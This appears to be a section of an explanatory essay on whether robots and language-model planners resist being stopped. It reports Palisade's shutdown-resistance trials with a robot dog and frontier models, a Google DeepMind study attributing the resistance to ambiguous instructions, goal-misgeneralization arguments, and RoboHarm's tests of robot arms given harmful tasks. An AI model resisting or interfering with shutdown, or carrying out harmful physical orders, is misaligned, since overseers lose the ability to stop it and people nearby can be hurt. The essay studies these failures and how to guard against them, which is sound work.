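Critics can accept the skeptics' whole argument and still consider it irrelevant, because a robot can do harm without a motive. Nobody thinks the simulated robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons had a motive, and the robot in Urumqi kicked the boy in the stomach, whatever its reward had been.

Skeptics can accept this and keep their conclusion, which is about what the behaviour is evidence of. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such cases as accidents and recommend methods that engineers already use for other machines, such as fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit.

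The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. If a robot pushes people because contact carries no penalty, a penalty will help, and so will a stop button that every server can reach. If a robot were working to avoid being stopped, it might respond to a more prominent button by guarding against its use. The explanation "it's only the reward" should not be reassuring, because engineers who know that a reward encourages pushing, and have not changed it, know that the robot will probably push.

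### An explanation that fits every trained agent

We can explain almost anything a trained agent does well by saying that it raised the return. That explanation would fit both a walking controller with no model of the world and a general agent that had learned to deceive its operators for reward, so we can't use it to distinguish narrow agents from general ones.

This objection seriously weakens the step from "the reward explains it" to "so it isn't resistance to control". The skeptics need a different kind of evidence, behaviour that distinguishes a narrow robot from a general one, and they have some. TurtleBot went around sofas because pushing them had never worked. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the imitation-trained arm closed its gripper on empty air where a bottle used to be, which a robot pursuing the bottle would not do. Failures like these are better evidence of what a robot has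 learned than its successes are.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point precisely. Let D be the hypothesis that a robot has a general drive to overcome restraint, and B some behaviour. Then

odds of D after seeing B = odds of D before × P(B if D) / P(B if not D)

If both kinds of robot would behave the same way, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The numbers in the table are invented and start from a 0.1 percent chance that a given robot has such a drive.

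| Observation | Probability with a drive | Probability without | Chance of a drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees its trapped foot | 95% | 90% | 0.11% |
| Shields its off switch from a hand but not from a branch | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Has the opportunity to shield it and doesn't | 50% | 99% | 0.05% |
| Never has the opportunity | – | – | 0.1% |

The skeptics are right that freeing a foot hardly changes anything. But nearly all the robots in the earlier sections never had the opportunity to protect their off switches, so their behavior doesn't support the skeptics' argument either.

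The 1 percent in the table also depends on how the robot was trained. A robot that lost reward whenever someone stopped it might learn to shield its switch without any general drive, as the section on interruption describes. Its behaviour would then be resistance to control but poor evidence of general autonomy. The skeptics' conclusion combines a claim about resistance with a claim about autonomy, and a single observation could refute one without refuting the other.

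### Behaviour that carries over from training

Skeptics tend to explain a robot's persistence by what it practised, so behaviour in unfamiliar situations is a harder test of their explanation. The robot ANYmal kept doing its task while walking through brambles, which nobody had simulated. But in an unfamiliar situation, an agent might also keep pursuing a goal that only looked like the right one in training.

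In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that fits the reward in every training situation, then competently pursues it in a new situation where it no longer fits. Thorstad cites a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues on the problem, and Summerfield and colleagues, despite their doubts, list it among the reasons why scheming is possible in theory. Suppose a delivery robot has only earned reward while moving. "Deliver the parcel" and "keep moving" would then fit its training equally well. Only a situation where the two goals call for different behavior, such as a cancelled delivery, would show which one it had learned.

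In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar turned this worry into a mathematical argument, which Thorstad sets out and criticises. They assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut itself down or go on to other unfamiliar situations, at least one of which it can always return to.

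If a learned reward makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the values it gives to being shut down and to the returnable place produces a reward under which shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. The two rewards are equally likely, so the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most one half. Every further returnable place adds another swap and lowers the chance again.

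Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. He argues that leading AI systems also learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, so training constrains what they do in situations they haven't encountered.

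This is a good reply for language models. It works less well for a policy that turns joint angles into motor targets, which has probably not learned a general concept of being asked to stop. For such policies, the skeptics answer that one taken far outside its training usually becomes clumsy before it becomes strategic. When a joint had turned through a full circle, the 2019 ANYmal failed to get up, but it didn't pursue some other goal. Training can also include stop commands, as it did for ANYmal's walking controller, so that stopping is familiar. Thorstad likes the general idea of giving agents ample practice with shutdown requests.

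Still, the evidence covers only the conditions outside training that someone has tested. It is stronger for obstacles such as brambles and mud than for a person trying to open the robot's battery compartment.

### When a language model does the planning

The skeptics' argument is about policies that control movement, but engineers increasingly use a language model to direct such policies. The language model takes in instructions and camera images and selects what the robot should do next, and the policy moves the legs. Such a robot combines a language model that may well have information about off switches with a body that keeps going when something gets in its way.

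In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog on patrol resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the real robot could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

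The test, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) dates to December 2025, shows that a planner's resistance to shutdown can carry over when it has a body to direct. The planner was a language model, and the resistance came from it rather than from the policy that moved the dog's legs. The paper therefore goes too far in one respect when it treats the test as a sign that the problem may not be limited to chatbots and language models.

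A test of harmful orders also shows a difference between the planner and the machinery below it. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* describes how a group called RoboHarm had three AI systems control a robot arm and gave them five tasks that most people would refuse. Each system had 20 trials per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab a realistic doll all 20 times, but refused only once in the 80 trials of the other four tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused the doll task once. Many of both models' other attempts failed because the robot was too clumsy. MolmoAct2, which turns images and instructions directly into movement, completed 6 of its 100 trials. It can't answer in words, so the researchers could not tell whether it had refused the rest or failed at them.

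### The dispute over the cause

The robot dog experiment came after the software tests in the first section, in which asking for the next mathematics problem triggered a shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind built their own version of these tests to find out why models resisted shutdown, and ran the model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results.

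| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing its task | 100% |

This measure is strict, since a model that paused to look around before complying counted as a failure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. But a model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent, and the researchers say that resistance might reappear with more runs or a modified test.

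They also read the model's written reasoning. In 89 percent of the runs where the model had been told to comply and did not do so at once, this reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. They compare this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume the real challenge is to get around the announcement. They conclude that the test points to "accident risk" from unclear instructions and gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule one out.

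Palisade's later results, on the thirteen models mentioned in the first section, are less reassuring. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn*, eight of the thirteen interfered at least once in 1,000 attempts without such an instruction, and six still did when directly commanded to allow shutdown.

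The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind tested three models, but not xAI's Grok 4, the most resistant model in Palisade's work. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished, but in only 2 percent when told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test and found them less effective than the instructions it had written itself.

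Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. Google DeepMind had put its clarified instructions in the user's message. The lower compliance matters for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt.

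Unclear instructions alone don't easily explain one of Palisade's findings. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again, which doesn't make the instructions any less clear. Google DeepMind's models complied even when told they would be wiped, but they had also been told that shutdown took priority. A weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions can override, would fit both results. So would a tendency to treat a dramatic warning as another hint that the situation is a puzzle. Palisade admits that it has no robust explanation, and Digi24 reports that Marshall also considers the cause of the remaining resistance an open question.

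Readers who commented on the Google DeepMind post disagreed about how much it matters why a model avoids shutdown. One commenter, apparently from the team, distinguished a narrow form of the instrumental reason, in which shutdown would interrupt the model's current task, from a general form, in which training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. The commenter thought the narrow form explained everything in the test, and found it much less worrying because an instruction that puts shutdown first can override it.

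Another commenter replied that the narrow form is the whole problem, because a model that works out afresh in every task that it had better stay on will behave, over many tasks, much like one with a permanent drive. Instructions can forbid only the unwanted behaviour that people think of. The central disagreement is over whether people can reliably control a model's goals by telling it what its goals are.

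The patrol is a task of this kind, so the narrow explanation may also cover the robot dog. The explanations make different predictions. If the dog resisted only because shutdown would cut its patrol short, it should comply when the order comes after the patrol ends, or when its instructions prioritize shutdown as clearly as Google DeepMind's instructions did. If it still resisted in both cases, that would be strong evidence against the narrow explanation.

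The skeptics can reply that none of this concerns persistence in the policies that move legs and grippers. The dog's walking controller would probably have stopped if the planner had sent a stop command. That is a fair defence of their argument about motor policies, but it doesn't extend to the whole robot. Because the policy follows the planner's commands, whether the robot yields to a person also depends on the planner. If the planner kept sending walk commands while a person held the dog back, the policy would push against the person, using the skill at overcoming obstacles that it learned in training.

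Engineers can connect the stop button directly to the motors or to a separate safety controller, so that the planner doesn't decide whether the robot stops. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a system access only to what its job requires. A planner that patrols a room needs to send movement commands but doesn't need access to the shutdown system. It could still use those commands to move the robot away from the person coming to press the button.
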